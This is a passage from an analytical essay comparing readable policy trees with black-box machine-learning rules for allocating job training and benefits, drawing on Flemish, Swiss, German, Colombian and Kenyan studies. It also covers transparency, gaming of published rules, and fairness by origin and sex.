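These percentages cover only the people whose assignment changed, and those are different people under each rule. A rule with large gains for a few people can look better than one with smaller gains for many. The averages for all jobseekers avoid this problem, and they differ little. Jobseekers worked 16.1 of the 30 months under the actual allocation, 16.3 under the depth-3 tree and 16.4 under the best black box. The black box therefore adds about nine days of work per jobseeker over two and a half years, and the tree adds about three days fewer. Because the published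 averages are rounded to one decimal place, the tree could achieve anywhere from a third to all of the black box's gain.

The gains are small overall because only 6% of jobseekers got a place. The people who moved gained an average of two to three months of work each, which is a lot for someone who would otherwise be unemployed.

Changing the mix of programmes had a larger effect than the choice between tree and black box. In another simulation, the researchers kept the total number of places but let a depth-3 tree divide them freely among the three programmes. The tree put everyone into short training. Average time in work rose to 16.5 months, a better result than the best black box achieved when it had to fill the existing mix. People whose assignment changed worked 24.2% more and were unemployed for 19.4% less time. Short courses cost less than long ones but probably more than a month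 of orientation training, so the new mix might need a bigger budget.

Cockx and colleagues calculated all these gains from the forest's own estimates, and they don't describe testing the finished rules on a separate group of jobseekers. The figures therefore show how well each rule would do if the estimates were right. Some of the most important estimates rest on little evidence. Only roughly 50 people in short training (about 4%) and 40 in long training (about 3%) were born in the Eastern EU. The forest also draws on similar people born elsewhere, but a rule that gives vocational training to every Eastern European over 28, and to nobody else, relies heavily on fewer than 100 past trainees.

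### Switzerland: when one programme is best for almost everyone

Mascolo, Bearth and colleagues (2025), in *From Average Effects to Targeted Assignment*, applied the same kind of forest to people in Switzerland who became unemployed in 2014 and early 2015. They split the data into three parts so that they could evaluate each rule on people whose data had not been used to produce it. They analysed 113,329 citizens and settled immigrants separately from 34,229 immigrants with temporary permits.

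More than half of these people joined a programme within six months. The largest programme was a temporary wage subsidy, which tops up the pay of people who accept a temporary job that pays less than their unemployment benefit. The others were basic courses in skills such as applying for jobs, training courses in languages or computing, and unpaid work outside the regular labour market. For permanent residents, only the subsidy increased employment, by 0.74 months in the third year after it began. Basic courses slightly reduced employment, and the other two programmes made no clear difference. For temporary residents, all four programmes raised employment in the third year, and the subsidy raised it most.

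With unlimited places, the black-box rule gave 99.7% of permanent residents the subsidy, and the trees gave it to all of them. Both rules led to 9.52 months of work in the third year, compared with 9.04 under the caseworkers. The trees lose nothing here because there is nothing to personalise, and an office could offer everyone the subsidy without using a tree.

That is a big extrapolation, however, because the estimates rely on one person's subsidy not affecting another person's chance of a job. Mascolo and colleagues justify this assumption by the programmes' small size relative to the labour market. If nearly every unemployed person had a subsidy, employers might replace regular staff with subsidised workers, and the assumption would probably fail. The researchers recommend expanding the subsidy gradually and watching for such distortions.

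When each programme had only its existing number of places, permanent residents worked 9.07 months under the depth-3 tree and 9.15 under the black box. The tree added less than a day of work over the caseworkers' assignments, 27% of the roughly three days that the black box added. But it left 67% of people without any programme, compared with 43% under the caseworkers, and gave nobody a basic course. The tree's main advantage may be that it achieves about the same employment as the caseworkers with far fewer courses, which a measure based only on months of work doesn't capture.

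Temporary residents worked between 7.92 and 7.95 months under trees of depth 2 to 4, compared with 7.99 under the caseworkers and 8.08 under the black box. The trees probably did worse because they left too many places empty. About 70% of temporary residents got no programme under the trees, compared with 40% under the caseworkers, although every programme helped them on average. A tree assigns everyone in an end group to the same programme, so it can use a programme with few places only if it finds a small enough group. Leaving places empty does little harm to permanent residents, because most of the programmes don't help them.

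As in Flanders, changing the number of places mattered more than changing the rule. With twice as many subsidised jobs, a depth-3 tree gave permanent residents 9.24 months of work, more than the black box did with the existing number of jobs.

### German welfare recipients

In Germany the tree did better than in Switzerland, but it still lost more than half of the black box's gain. *Active labor market policies for the long-term unemployed* (Goller, Lechner and colleagues, 2021) studied 302,626 welfare recipients, most of them long out of work, and three programmes that started in early 2010. One taught people to choose suitable vacancies and apply for them, another addressed problems that made them hard to employ, and the third used private agencies to find them jobs. The programmes added between 26 and 54 days of regular work over three years, depending on the programme and the participant's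 sex.

The researchers simulated new allocations for a random 10,000 people. The caseworkers' choices led to an average of 171.3 days in work, the same as random assignment. With the existing number of places, the best black box reached 178.2 days. Trees reached 172.5 at depth 2, 174.0 at depth 3 and 174.4 at depth 4, retaining 18%, 40% and 46% of the black box's gain. Giving priority to the people who had been out of work longest would have added less than a day.

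The depth-4 tree first splits people by whether they earned more than €1,044 in the past year. Men who earned less get no programme, and women who earned less are sorted by occupation and type of local labour market. The tree assigns no men to private placement agencies, the programme that helps men most, because women gain even more from it. Goller and colleagues point out that their tree strongly favours West Germany and places with plenty of jobs, and could therefore widen the gap between east and west. A black box that maximised the same outcome might do this too, but officials would have to analyse its decisions to find out.

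### The limits of gain retained

The table compares the caseworkers' allocations with those of a depth-3 tree and the best black box, each using the existing number of places on every programme.

| Study | Outcome | Caseworkers | Tree | Black box | Gain retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cockx and colleagues | Months in work out of 30 | 16.1 | 16.3 | 16.4 | About 70% by the researchers' measure |
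| Mascolo and colleagues, permanent residents | Months in work in third year | 9.04 | 9.07 | 9.15 | 27% |
| Mascolo and colleagues, temporary residents | Months in work in third year | 7.99 | 7.95 | 8.08 | Negative |
| Goller and colleagues | Days in work over three years | 171.3 | 174.0 | 178.2 | 40% |

The percentages vary widely, but the absolute losses are similar. In every row, using the tree means two to four fewer days of work per jobseeker over the period the researchers measured. When the total gain is small, a slight change in the tree's gain shifts the percentage a lot. If the Swiss tree had added 0.03 months more for permanent residents, it would have retained 55% of the gain instead of 27%.

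The percentage lost also depends on the baseline. Zhang's one-sentence rule for posting shopping discounts lost only 7% of the best black box's total profit, but about 35% of the black box's gain over sending the discount to everyone. The rule kept about 65% of that gain, close to the Flemish figure. An agency considering a tree should therefore ask for the loss in months or money as well as the percentage.

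### What determines the loss

Targeting can achieve little if a programme helps everyone about equally. Suppose that an office has one programme, that individual effects follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and that the office gives its places to the people with the highest scores. Compared with a lottery for the same places, the average outcome over all jobseekers improves by

gain = ρ · σ · φ(z)

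Here ρ is the correlation between the scores and the true effects, which equals 1 if the scores are perfect. φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at the cut-off with just enough people above it to fill the places. It is 0.12 when there are places for 6% of people and 0.40 when there are places for half, then falls to zero as the share with places approaches 100%.

In Flanders, the estimated effects of short training had a standard deviation of 2.2 months. With perfect scores and places for 6% of jobseekers, the formula gives a gain of 0.26 months, close to the 0.3 months in the simulations. With places for half of them, the gain would be 0.88 months. Swiss wage subsidies reached about a quarter of the unemployed, so there were far more places to reallocate. But individual effects on third-year employment ranged only from about half a month below the average to one month above it,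 which left little to gain from reallocating them.

When places are scarce, a tree must also find a group that gains a lot and is about the right size. In Flanders, people over 28 from the Eastern EU were such a group. They made up about 4% of jobseekers, and two programmes each had places for 2%. This may explain why the tree relied on country of birth. None of the Flemish simulations shows how well a tree would do without that variable.

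Extra depth helped most in Germany, where the share of the gain retained rose from 18% at depth 2 to 40% at depth 3 and then levelled off. In Switzerland, trees of depth 2, 3 and 4 performed almost equally well for permanent residents. Retaining 45% of the gain required a tree with seven levels of questions and up to 128 end groups. A caseworker could still apply it to one person by asking seven questions, but few people could keep the whole rule in mind.

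Restricting the variables a rule may use can also make it perform worse. A black box normally draws on everything in the file, whereas the designers of a tree often choose a short list in advance. A comparison between the two then combines the loss from the tree's simple form with the loss from having less information, which would also affect a black box limited to the same list. Mascolo and colleagues tested the effect of a short list for permanent residents by adding language ability, region, town size and a longer work history to the original seven variables. The depth-3 tree improved only from 9.07 to 9.08 months, so the short list was not the main problem in their case.

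Sometimes the short list is a practical requirement. Indonesia has two subsidised health insurance schemes for poorer households, one run by the central government and the other by regional governments. In *Using policy learning to inform health insurance targeting*, Shah, Hidayat and Jones (2025) asked which scheme would better protect each household from health costs above 10% of its non-food spending. They used a wide range of data from a national survey to adjust for differences between the households in each scheme. But they limited the allocation rule to the kinds of facts the government already uses in its proxy means test, such as household size, wall material and refrigerator ownership, so that officials could apply it.

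Shah and colleagues studied both trees and threshold rules, which enrol a household in the regional scheme when its predicted benefit is high enough, and showed how to combine the two. The learned rules lowered the expected risk of very high health costs, whether the regional scheme had unlimited places or places for only 10% of households. But a rule that combines trees and thresholds is harder to read than a single tree. The rules also tended to send urban households with better facilities to the regional scheme, especially when places were scarce. An official who wanted to give the scarce places to the worst-off households might reject that result.

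The search for a tree may also add to the loss. The Flemish program kept within the limits on places by switching each end group that broke them to its next best programme. Cockx and colleagues note that this method may miss the best tree, so an exact search might have retained more than 70%.

### Is there a trade-off at all?

If Rudin is right that simple models usually predict as well as complex ones, the loss from using a tree could be close to zero. Some of the evidence on allocation supports this. For example, a depth-2 tree matched the black box in Athey and Wager's analysis of California's GAIN programme.

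*Optimal multi-action treatment allocation* (Ahrens, Stampi-Bombelli and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment in Zurich that put a tree into use. The researchers worked with the city to encourage 5,145 immigrants newly eligible for Swiss citizenship to apply. They wrote three letters, each aimed at one obstacle: one explained the procedure, one set out the requirements, and one, from the mayor, was meant to make people feel welcome. In the first phase, they sent letters at random to 60% of the immigrants and learned a tree from the results, using characteristics such as age, nationality and residency. In the second phase, they split 1,717 of the remaining immigrants into two halves, using the tree to choose letters for one and a lottery for the other.

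Ahrens and colleagues found that the tree captured most of the variation in effects that a black-box rule could find. It raised applications by more than any single letter sent to everyone would have, but the difference was not statistically significant. Fewer than 900 people got the letter that the tree assigned to them, so the experiment could have detected only a large advantage. The effects of the letters also differed only moderately from person to person, so the tree, the black box and a single letter for everyone should all perform similarly. The experiment is therefore evidence that little is lost by using a tree, but only for a policy in which personalising the choice adds little.

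The Flemish, German and Swiss simulations show a clear loss from using a tree when places are limited, so there is sometimes a trade-off. However, simulations can easily overstate a black box's advantage, because a rule that picks the option with the highest estimate for each person will sometimes pick one that is highest only by chance, as in the example of the eight jobseekers. This is usually less of a problem for a tree, because it averages the estimates over whole groups before comparing them.

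The individual estimates in these studies are noisy. In Flanders, only about a third of the individual effects of short training were statistically distinguishable from zero. In Germany, the estimated effects of the application course on women had a standard deviation of 15 days, while the typical standard error of each estimate was 16 days. Much of the apparent variation between women could therefore be noise, although some of the error may be common to all the women, which would make each estimate less certain without spreading the estimates further apart. The estimated effects of private placement on women had the widest spread, with a standard deviation of 27 days and a typical standard error of 25, and Goller and colleagues take this spread as a sign of real differences.

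In Sharma and Wilder's five randomised trials, selecting people by estimated effect clearly beat selecting them by need in only one trial with realistic estimates, but in all five with artificially accurate ones. The Flemish simulation is closer to the second case, because it treats the forest's estimates as correct when it adds up the gains. In real use, a black box would probably achieve less than 19.3%, and the tree less than 15.0%. Since the black box relies more on individual estimates, its gain would probably shrink more, and the tree's true share of the gain may be above 70%. The Swiss results are a reason for caution, because trees retained much less there even with separate data.

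An agency could settle the question with a trial, but it would have to be large. In the Flemish data, the number of months worked has a standard deviation of about ten. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 months between the tree and the black box, an agency would have to randomly assign more than 300,000 jobseekers to one rule or the other, about five times as many as the study covered. A more efficient trial would run both rules on everyone and randomly assign only the jobseekers on whom the rules disagree. If the rules disagreed about one jobseeker in ten, the trial would need about 3,000 such people, and the agency could find them among some 31,000 jobseekers.

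## Why officials and claimants might want a readable rule

In the Flemish, Swiss and German simulations, jobseekers worked two to four fewer days on average under a tree than under the best black box. As reasons to accept this loss, Cockx and colleagues suggest that caseworkers are more likely to apply a rule they understand and that society is more likely to accept a transparent one. Supporters of readable rules add that governments owe refused applicants reasons they can check, that readers can find faults in a rule before it takes effect, and that elected bodies can change it. Most of these arguments depend on people understanding trees better than black boxes.

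### Will caseworkers follow it?

A rule has no effect if caseworkers ignore it. Cockx and colleagues argue that caseworkers will distrust a black box because nobody can expect them to know how it reached its recommendations. They did not test this, and their simulations assume that everyone gets the programme the rule assigns.

Caseworkers can understand a rule and still have reasons to ignore it, such as the Flemish agency's placement targets. Cockx and colleagues sorted jobseekers into eight groups by how much the programmes would help them. Without a programme, the group that gained most would have worked only 13 of the next 30 months, and the group that gained least would have worked 19. Short vocational training would raise these figures to about 21 and 20 months, but a caseworker with a placement target would probably see the people who gain most as a risk. A caseworker who reads the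 tree learns whom to send but not how much each person would gain, and knowing the gains might change the caseworker's mind.

A readable rule is also easier to disagree with. A caseworker who thinks it wrong to refuse everyone under 28 can see that the Flemish tree does this, and may override it. With a black box, the same caseworker might accept each refusal because nothing about it looks odd. Rehill and Biddle (2023), in *Fairness Implications of Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimation with Machine Learning Methods*, worry about this kind of deference and argue that a model officials can't understand can lead them to worse decisions than a simpler analysis would. If an agency adopts a tree, its staff might therefore follow the rule less often but raise more useful objections. The agency could test this by randomly giving some offices a tree and others a black box, and counting how often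 caseworkers override each one.

### Reasons that an applicant can use

Some legal systems give people a right to reasons for a decision. Even where the law gives no such right, someone refused a place should be able to find out why, check that the office had the facts right, and argue that the decision was wrong.

Suppose a 35-year-old jobseeker born in Poland has worked in Belgium for eight of the last 24 months, but the office's file shows ten. The Flemish tree should assign her to short vocational training, but because of the error it assigns her to long training. She can find the error herself because the tree uses only three facts about her, all of which she knows better than the office does. With a black box, she would have to check dozens of entries without knowing which ones mattered.

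However, the office can show her the file, fix the mistake and run the black box again without needing a readable rule. It can arguably also give her a better reason for a refusal. "We expect this course to add one month of work for you, and we only had places for people who would gain five" describes the actual ground for the decision, while a readable rule might cite only a fact correlated with it, such as "You are 27".

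Nobody can check an estimate for one person, such as the figure of one month. Such estimates are also fragile. Cockx and colleagues examined how much weight the forest gave each past jobseeker when estimating one person's gain. In very rare cases, a single past jobseeker supplied as much as a quarter of the total weight, so an applicant's predicted gain might largely reflect that jobseeker's outcome. Estimates for whole groups are much steadier.

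Policy trees help applicants most when the office has made a mistake about them. They help much less when the record is correct and the applicant thinks the rule itself is wrong, because the applicant can see which rule to challenge but not the evidence behind it.

### Finding faults before anyone is refused

Anyone who reads the Flemish tree can see that it uses country of birth. Cockx and colleagues consider this an advantage even if the criterion is unacceptable, because the agency can then forbid it and search for the best tree without it. They did not run that search.

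An agency can also check a black box for objectionable patterns by applying it to past jobseekers and tabulating who gets a place. A table by country of birth would have shown much the same thing. The agency needs such tables for a tree too, because a question about recent work in Belgium can exclude a group without mentioning it.

Auditors who rely on tables find only what they think to look for. Few would have thought to check the month in which unemployment began, but anyone who reads the depth-4 Flemish tree will see it there.

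But readers notice only errors that look strange. If the search had picked up a chance pattern in something that plausibly affects training, such as age or education, most readers would have accepted it and perhaps come up with their own explanation.

### Debate and amendment

Rehill and Biddle distinguish between models that inform a decision and models that make one. An evaluation of a training programme normally informs people, who then analyse the options, consult those affected, coordinate with other departments and make value judgements before anything changes. When a model makes the decision, as a learned allocation rule does, its designers either skip these steps or settle them in the code. If the rule is a tree, the government can restore the steps by publishing a draft, inviting comments and putting it to a vote, as it could with any list of eligibility categories.

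Officials can also work out the effects of an amendment. In the earlier example of eight jobseekers, councillors who thought the age cutoff of 31 unfair to younger people could lower it to 25. This would lose one month of work and use two more places, which they might decide was worth it. In a tree of several levels, the questions below the top one are usually no longer the best choices once the top one changes, so the analysts should search again with the amendment as a fixed condition.

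An opponent could reply that politicians can control a rule without reading it. They can decide which outcome a black box should maximise, which facts it may not use and how much extra weight to give to poor people. These decisions, and the number of places on each programme, often matter more than a rule's cut-offs. A council debating whether the age limit should be 28 or 30 may never ask whether months in work is the right outcome to maximise.

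This seems to me an argument for debating the goals as well as the rule.

 

Councillors who change the goals of a black box can see the effect only through tables that officials prepare. If the rule is a tree, councillors can read the new version and compare it with the old one.

### Do people understand trees better?

*It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) reports two online studies of 168 people each. One recruited people who work in education and used models that predicted which Portuguese pupils would fail their final year, so that a school could offer extra tutoring to a quarter of the pupils. The other recruited people who work in property and used models that predicted which houses in King County, Washington, would sell for at least $645,000, so that tax assessors could choose a quarter of the houses to inspect.

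Each participant saw one readable model (a decision tree or a linear formula) and one black box, in random order. Some of the black boxes came with a SHAP chart, which shows how much each fact about a case pushed the prediction up or down. Everyone read a description of each model and of how much each characteristic mattered overall. For the readable model, they also saw the tree diagram or the formula. They then predicted the model's output for one pupil or house, named the characteristic that mattered most to the model, and rated how well they understood it.

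Readable models had no significant advantage on either task. Participants predicted the output best with a black box, which in the education study was the one without a chart. They did worst at naming the most important characteristic when they had a tree. Many picked the characteristic at the top or bottom of the diagram, although the instructions showed that another mattered more. In both studies, people found the readable models more confusing, and Bell and colleagues suspect information overload. In the education study, participants who said they were confused predicted much worse than the others, except with the black box without a chart, which gave them the least to read.

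These results count against the idea that people grasp a tree at a glance, but they are weaker evidence about allocation. Each participant made only one prediction per model, and there were only two possible answers, so a sensible guess would often have been right. A rough idea of what a model does is least useful to an applicant close to a cut-off. Anyone who follows a tree's diagram carefully will get the right answer every time, which nobody can do with a forest of hundreds of trees. Bell and colleagues also concede that the question about the most important characteristic misled some people, who answered for the case in front of them instead of the whole model. An applicant mostly needs to know what decided their own case. Participants spent about ten minutes on the survey with nothing at stake, whereas a caseworker who used the same tree every week would presumably learn it.

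Earlier research is mixed. Bell and colleagues cite one study in which trees were among the models that users understood best, and another in which staff preferred a system whose explanations made no sense to them over one with no explanations. People's own sense of whether they understand a rule is therefore a poor measure of their actual understanding.

The experiment also bears on Rudin's claim that simple models predict about as well as complex ones. In both studies, the best readable model and the best black box had almost the same overall accuracy. But when places are limited, the accuracy that matters is among the highest-ranked cases. Among the quarter of houses that each model ranked highest, the best black box was right 85% of the time, compared with 78% for the best readable model.

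If many applicants misread trees, they will need help from advisers, lawyers or unions to use them. A few careful readers are enough to find faults in a rule and debate it, so the experiment weakens these arguments for trees less than it weakens the argument about individual applicants.

### Ten weeks apart

Two jobseekers were born in Romania and have each worked in Belgium for four of the last 24 months. One is 28.1 years old and the other 28.3. The Flemish tree assigns short vocational training to the older one and nothing to the younger one, who was born about ten weeks later. On average, this training adds 5.8 months of work for people born in the Eastern EU, and it seems unlikely that the benefit depends on being ten weeks older.

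Any rule that rations places needs a cutoff, and a black-box ranking also separates nearly identical people. Under a ranking, though, the person who just misses out has a smaller predicted gain than everyone who got a place. The 28.1-year-old whom the tree excludes may have one of the largest predicted gains in Flanders, while the tree gives places on orientation training to people who hardly benefit from it.

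The evidence for an age limit is also thin. Cockx and colleagues tested whether each characteristic, taken alone, changed a programme's effect on work over 30 months, and found significant differences only for country of birth and knowledge of Dutch. Age may matter in combination with other characteristics, but the limit of 28.1 may also be there because it shrinks the group of Eastern Europeans to fit the number of places. If so, the younger jobseeker was left out because there were too few places.

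The depth-4 tree, learned from the same records, replaces 28.2 with 34.9. The table shows what each tree would give three jobseekers born in the Eastern EU who speak a little Dutch.

| Jobseeker | Depth-3 tree | Depth-4 tree |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 25, four months of recent work in Belgium | No programme | Long vocational training |
| Aged 30, four months of recent work in Belgium | Short vocational training | Long vocational training |
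| Aged 30, no recent work in Belgium | Short vocational training | No programme |

The answer changes for all three jobseekers when the analysts allow one more question in the tree. Each answer comes with a clear reason, but that reason depends on a technical choice the jobseekers had no part in.

An agency can soften the age cut-off by drawing lots among people within a year or two of it, or it can choose a round number and calculate how much is lost by doing so, but neither is a reason to consider age in the first place.

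### Readable is not the same as justified

The depth-4 tree splits claimants by whether their unemployment began in December 2014. Claimants can easily tell which group they are in, but nobody can say why the date should matter. To justify a rule, an agency needs evidence that the groups the rule separates benefit differently, and an argument that it is fair to treat them differently on that basis. Being able to read the rule doesn't provide either, but it makes it easier for people to ask for them.

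The evidence behind a policy tree usually comes from models that nobody can read. In the typical procedure that Rehill and Biddle describe, analysts fit three forests before they search for a tree. A sceptic could say that although the tree is readable, the judgement it summarises is not. An official who asks why Eastern Europeans should get short courses will have to look for the reason in the forests.

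The best reply is that an agency can check a tree without trusting the forests. The Flemish tree sorts people into only five groups, so the agency could hold a lottery for short training within one group and compare how long the winners and losers work afterwards. An effect of 5.8 months is much easier to detect than the gap between a tree and a black box, and a lottery with about 95 people would have an 80% chance of finding it. If the winners worked no longer than the losers, the agency would have good reason to drop that part of the rule, whatever the forests had predicted.

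An agency can test a black box in a similar way, by grouping people by their predicted gain. It would learn whether the predictions are right on average for each group, but not whether the reasons behind any one recommendation are good.

### Gaming a published rule

Disclosing a rule lets people try to game it, and a readable rule is easier to game because people can see what to change. Officials in Los Angeles have withheld information about their housing system for fear of gaming. An agency could likewise keep its tree secret, but applicants and legislators would then lose most of the benefits of a readable rule.

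Disclosure can go badly, as it did in Colombia. In the 1990s, the government began interviewing poor households and scoring each family from 0 (poorest) to 100 with a proxy means test. Urban families with a score of 47 or less qualified for subsidised health insurance, and later for other benefits. The central government wrote the questionnaire and the scoring program, but municipalities ran the interviews and processed the answers. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2010) examines records from 1994 to 2003 for about 18 million people in towns and cities.

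At first, many people thought an interview was enough to qualify, and the number of interviews jumped before local elections. Some time after July 1997, the government gave municipal officials the scoring formula. From 1998, far more families scored just below 47 than just above it, and the gap grew over time. Household surveys that had no bearing on benefits showed no such gap in 1997 or 2003, so the recession of 1999 cannot explain it.

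Camacho and Conover recalculated the scores from the recorded answers and found that most matched the originals, so whoever cheated had mainly changed the answers and let the program produce a low score. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day, all with a score of 31 and the same answers about schooling, earnings and possessions. In total, about 415,000 people had suspiciously similar answers. Of these, 97% scored below 47, compared with about half of the people in a national survey from 1993.

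The researchers estimate that about three million people had their scores changed, at a cost of about 7% of the health and social security budget. The estimate is rough, but the political pattern supports it. The jump at 47 was larger where mayoral elections were closer, but only in the six months before the vote. It was slightly smaller in places with more community organisations or newspaper readers, though this evidence is weaker. Camacho and Conover (2011), in the published version of the paper, call the behaviour corrupt, although some of the people whose scores fell may really have been poor.

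Officials seem to have done most of the cheating, and they learned the formula before the public did. This complicates the argument that elected bodies should be able to amend a readable rule, because local politicians had the most to gain from manipulating this one. In 2003 Colombia responded with a new questionnaire and a secret formula. Secrecy did not end the cheating. Camacho and Conover cite other researchers who found individuals manipulating the new census too.

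Households may pose less of a threat than officials. *The (Lack Of) Distortionary Effects of Proxy-Means Tests*, by Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues, studies an experiment in Indonesia. In randomly chosen provinces, the government added questions about flat-screen televisions and SIM cards to a census of 25 million households. Six months later, households there reported fewer televisions in a separate survey, but the difference soon faded and television sales did not change. However, households could only guess from the questions that televisions might count, and a published formula would have shown them by how much.

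An agency can also design a rule on the assumption that people will learn it. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) tested this with an app that recorded how 1,557 people in Kenya used their phones. They offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if the app classified them as, for example, a high earner. Each rule used at most three kinds of behaviour so that participants could follow it.

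In their model, a person who earns β for each extra unit of some behaviour, and whose cost rises with the square of the change, will change it by

change = β / c

where c measures how costly the behaviour is to change. The researchers estimated c by paying randomly chosen participants to make more calls, send more texts and so on. Outgoing texts were very easy to change and outgoing calls much harder. The standard rule for spotting high earners took away 0.395 cents for each text and added 0.625 cents for each call. By these estimates, a typical participant who knew the rule would send about 11 fewer texts a week but make only one more call. The researchers' own rule reduced the penalty on texts to 0.107 cents, which would lead the same person to send only three fewer.

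The table shows each rule's typical error in dollars, averaged over three characteristics that the app tried to detect. The average payment was about $3.

| | Participants did not know the rule | Participants knew the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rule | 4.00 | 4.93 |
| Rule designed to resist gaming | 3.80 | 4.31 |

Disclosing the standard rule raised its error by 23%. An agency that replaced a secret standard rule with a disclosed gaming-resistant one would see its error rise by only 8%, which is the researchers' measure of the loss of accuracy from transparency. Disclosing the gaming-resistant rule raised its error by 13% compared with keeping it secret. These figures come from a few hundred participant-weeks, and the rules were poor at detecting income to begin with, so another programme could easily see different percentages.

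Björkegren and colleagues argue that secrecy is a weak defence, because a rule can leak and an agency may take years to notice that people are gaming it. Secrecy did work in the short run, as participants who knew only that they should act like a high earner often changed their behaviour in the wrong direction. But gaming was at least 2.5 times as easy for the most able tenth of people as for the least able tenth, who in a benefits system may well be among those who most need help.

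People have a reason to game a tree near its cut-offs, because a small change in one answer can decide whether they get a benefit at all. Jobseekers can pretend to speak no Dutch, but they cannot easily change their age or country of birth. A designer who wants a published rule that nobody can game will therefore tend to choose facts that people cannot change, which are often the hardest to defend as grounds for refusing help.

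## Rules that depend on origin, language or sex

The Flemish tree uses country of birth and knowledge of Dutch to decide who gets training. A jobseeker over 28 from the Eastern EU always gets vocational training. A jobseeker over 28 from Morocco who speaks a little Dutch gets nothing, although Cockx and colleagues estimate that people born in Turkey or Morocco gain 4.6 months of work from short training, compared with an average of 3.4. People born outside the EU also need work more, since 61% of them had a job in 2018, compared with 76% of natives. The rule favours immigrants overall, but an official would struggle to explain to the Moroccan jobseeker why it offers them nothing.

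### Traits, stand-ins and unequal results

A rule can depend on a trait directly or through a stand-in, a variable that matters mainly because it indicates the trait. The Flemish question about recent work in Belgium may be a stand-in for recent arrival. The jobseekers who gained most from training had worked for only five of the previous 24 months on average, largely because most of them were new to the country.

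A rule can also treat groups unequally without using origin, language, sex or a proxy for them. Cockx and colleagues simulated a black box that gave priority in oversubscribed programmes to candidates with the most months of unemployment in the past ten years. Past unemployment is a sensible measure of hardship, but the people who gained most from training had only 1.6 months of it on record, so the priority worked against recent immigrants. Under this rule, the people whose assignment changed worked 6.6% more, compared with 19.3% under the best black box.

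Deleting a question about a trait does not remove other criteria that stand in for it. An agency can test whether a criterion matters in its own right or only stands in for origin by checking whether it still predicts the gain among people of the same origin. Knowledge of Dutch might pass this test, because language plausibly affects how much someone gets out of a course.

### Equal shares from a readable tree

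Bearth, Lechner and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning*, developed a method that weakens the link between protected traits and the programmes people are assigned but still produces a readable tree. They used Swiss records from 2003 on 64,262 unemployed people in German-speaking cantons. The protected traits were sex and nationality, which together make four groups. The tree could split on age, past earnings and whether the person had a degree, and it assigned each person to one of five programmes or to none.

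Some researchers judge fairness by comparing the groups' outcomes. Bearth and colleagues instead consider an allocation fair if it sends the same share of each group to each programme. They acknowledge that equal shares are not always sensible. For example, a course in the local language would only delay native speakers in finding work, so natives and foreigners should not be assigned to it at the same rate.

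The method has four steps:

1. A forest estimates each person's outcome under every programme, using everything in the file, including sex and nationality.
2. The analysts replace each characteristic that the tree may use with the person's rank within their own group. A foreign woman who earned more than 40% of foreign women gets a rank of 0.40, and so does a Swiss man who earned more than 40% of Swiss men.
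3. The usual search finds the best tree using these ranks. Ranks have the same distribution in every group, so a single cut-off divides every group in the same proportions.
4. The analysts translate each cut-off back into the original units. A cut at 0.40 might become 25,000 francs for foreign women and 50,000 for Swiss men.

Yes-or-no characteristics need an extra step, because many people share the same value. If 30% of a group have no degree, the method assigns them random ranks between 0 and 0.30, and assigns the others random ranks between 0.30 and 1. A cut at 0.50 then puts everyone without a degree on the lower side, along with two-sevenths of the graduates, whom the office has to choose by lot.

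The finished tree first splits people by sex and nationality, then applies a separate depth-3 tree to each of the four groups. People under 31 generally get a computer course. Older people get one only if they earned more than a threshold that varies by group, and otherwise get vocational training. Two people with the same age, degree and earnings can therefore get different courses because one is a Swiss man and the other a foreign woman. To equalise the groups' shares, the rule has to use the protected traits openly, which many people would consider discriminatory in itself.

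### What equal shares cost

The table shows the average months in work over 31 months under each rule, estimated on people whose records the researchers had not used to learn it. The association between group and programme is Cramér's V,

V = √( χ² / (N · (C − 1)) )

where χ² is the usual statistic for testing whether two classifications are independent, N is the number of people and C is the number of groups or of programmes in use, whichever is smaller. It is 0 if there is no association and 1 if the association is perfect.

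| Rule | Readable | Months in work | Association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers' choices | No | 14.53 | 0.065 |
| Black box | No | 18.17 | 0.097 |
| Black box, fairness-adjusted | No | 18.15 | 0.028 |
| Tree that may use sex and nationality | Yes | 17.91 | 0.459 |
| Tree without sex and nationality | Yes | 17.88 | 0.266 |
| Tree with adjusted outcome scores only | Yes | 17.88 | 0.248 |
| Tree with adjusted characteristics, translated back | Yes | 17.88 | 0.087 |
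| Tree with both adjusted, translated back | Yes | 17.88 | 0.077 |
| Computer course for everyone | Yes | 17.87 | 0 |

If there were only two groups of equal size, an association of 0.459 would mean that almost 40% of one group and 2% of the other got vocational training. At 0.266 the shares would be 20% and 3%, and at 0.077 they would be 22% and 16%. The formula gives lower values for rules that use many programmes. Measured in the same way as the trees, the caseworkers' association would be about 0.11 instead of 0.065, and the adjusted black box's would be about 0.05 instead of 0.028.

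Dropping sex and nationality removed less than half of the association, because age, earnings and degrees also differ between the groups. When Bearth and colleagues counted only work in the last 12 months of the period, the association was stronger for the tree that could not use the traits (0.354) than for the tree that could (0.252). Adjusting the characteristics reduced it to about 0.03. An agency that stops asking about sex may therefore make its rule less fair.

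Some association remains because the method adjusts each characteristic separately. For example, earnings might rise with age among Swiss men and fall with age among foreign women. A rule that selects older people with low earnings would then still select different shares of each group.

Bearth and colleagues conclude that making the tree fairer reduced its benefit only slightly in this case. The adjustment reduced time in work by 0.03 months, less than a day, whereas using a tree instead of the black box reduced it by about eight days. But even when the tree used sex and nationality, it added only about a day of work compared with giving everyone a computer course, and the adjustment removed three-quarters of that gain. The differences between these estimates are too small to establish which tree is better.

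The averages also hide individual losses. Compared with the tree that left out the traits, the adjusted tree gave 577 people (4.9%) an average of about 1.4 fewer months of work and 595 people about 1.3 more. Both groups were older than the rest and had earned much less, so equalising shares between the sexes and nationalities mostly moved benefits among people who were already badly off.

None of these simulated rules had a limit on places, and every one sent all or nearly all jobseekers on a programme, although in reality only about a quarter joined one. Equal shares would probably reduce the overall gains more in Flanders, where places were scarce and people of particular origins gained the most.

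### Why a short rule may ask about origin

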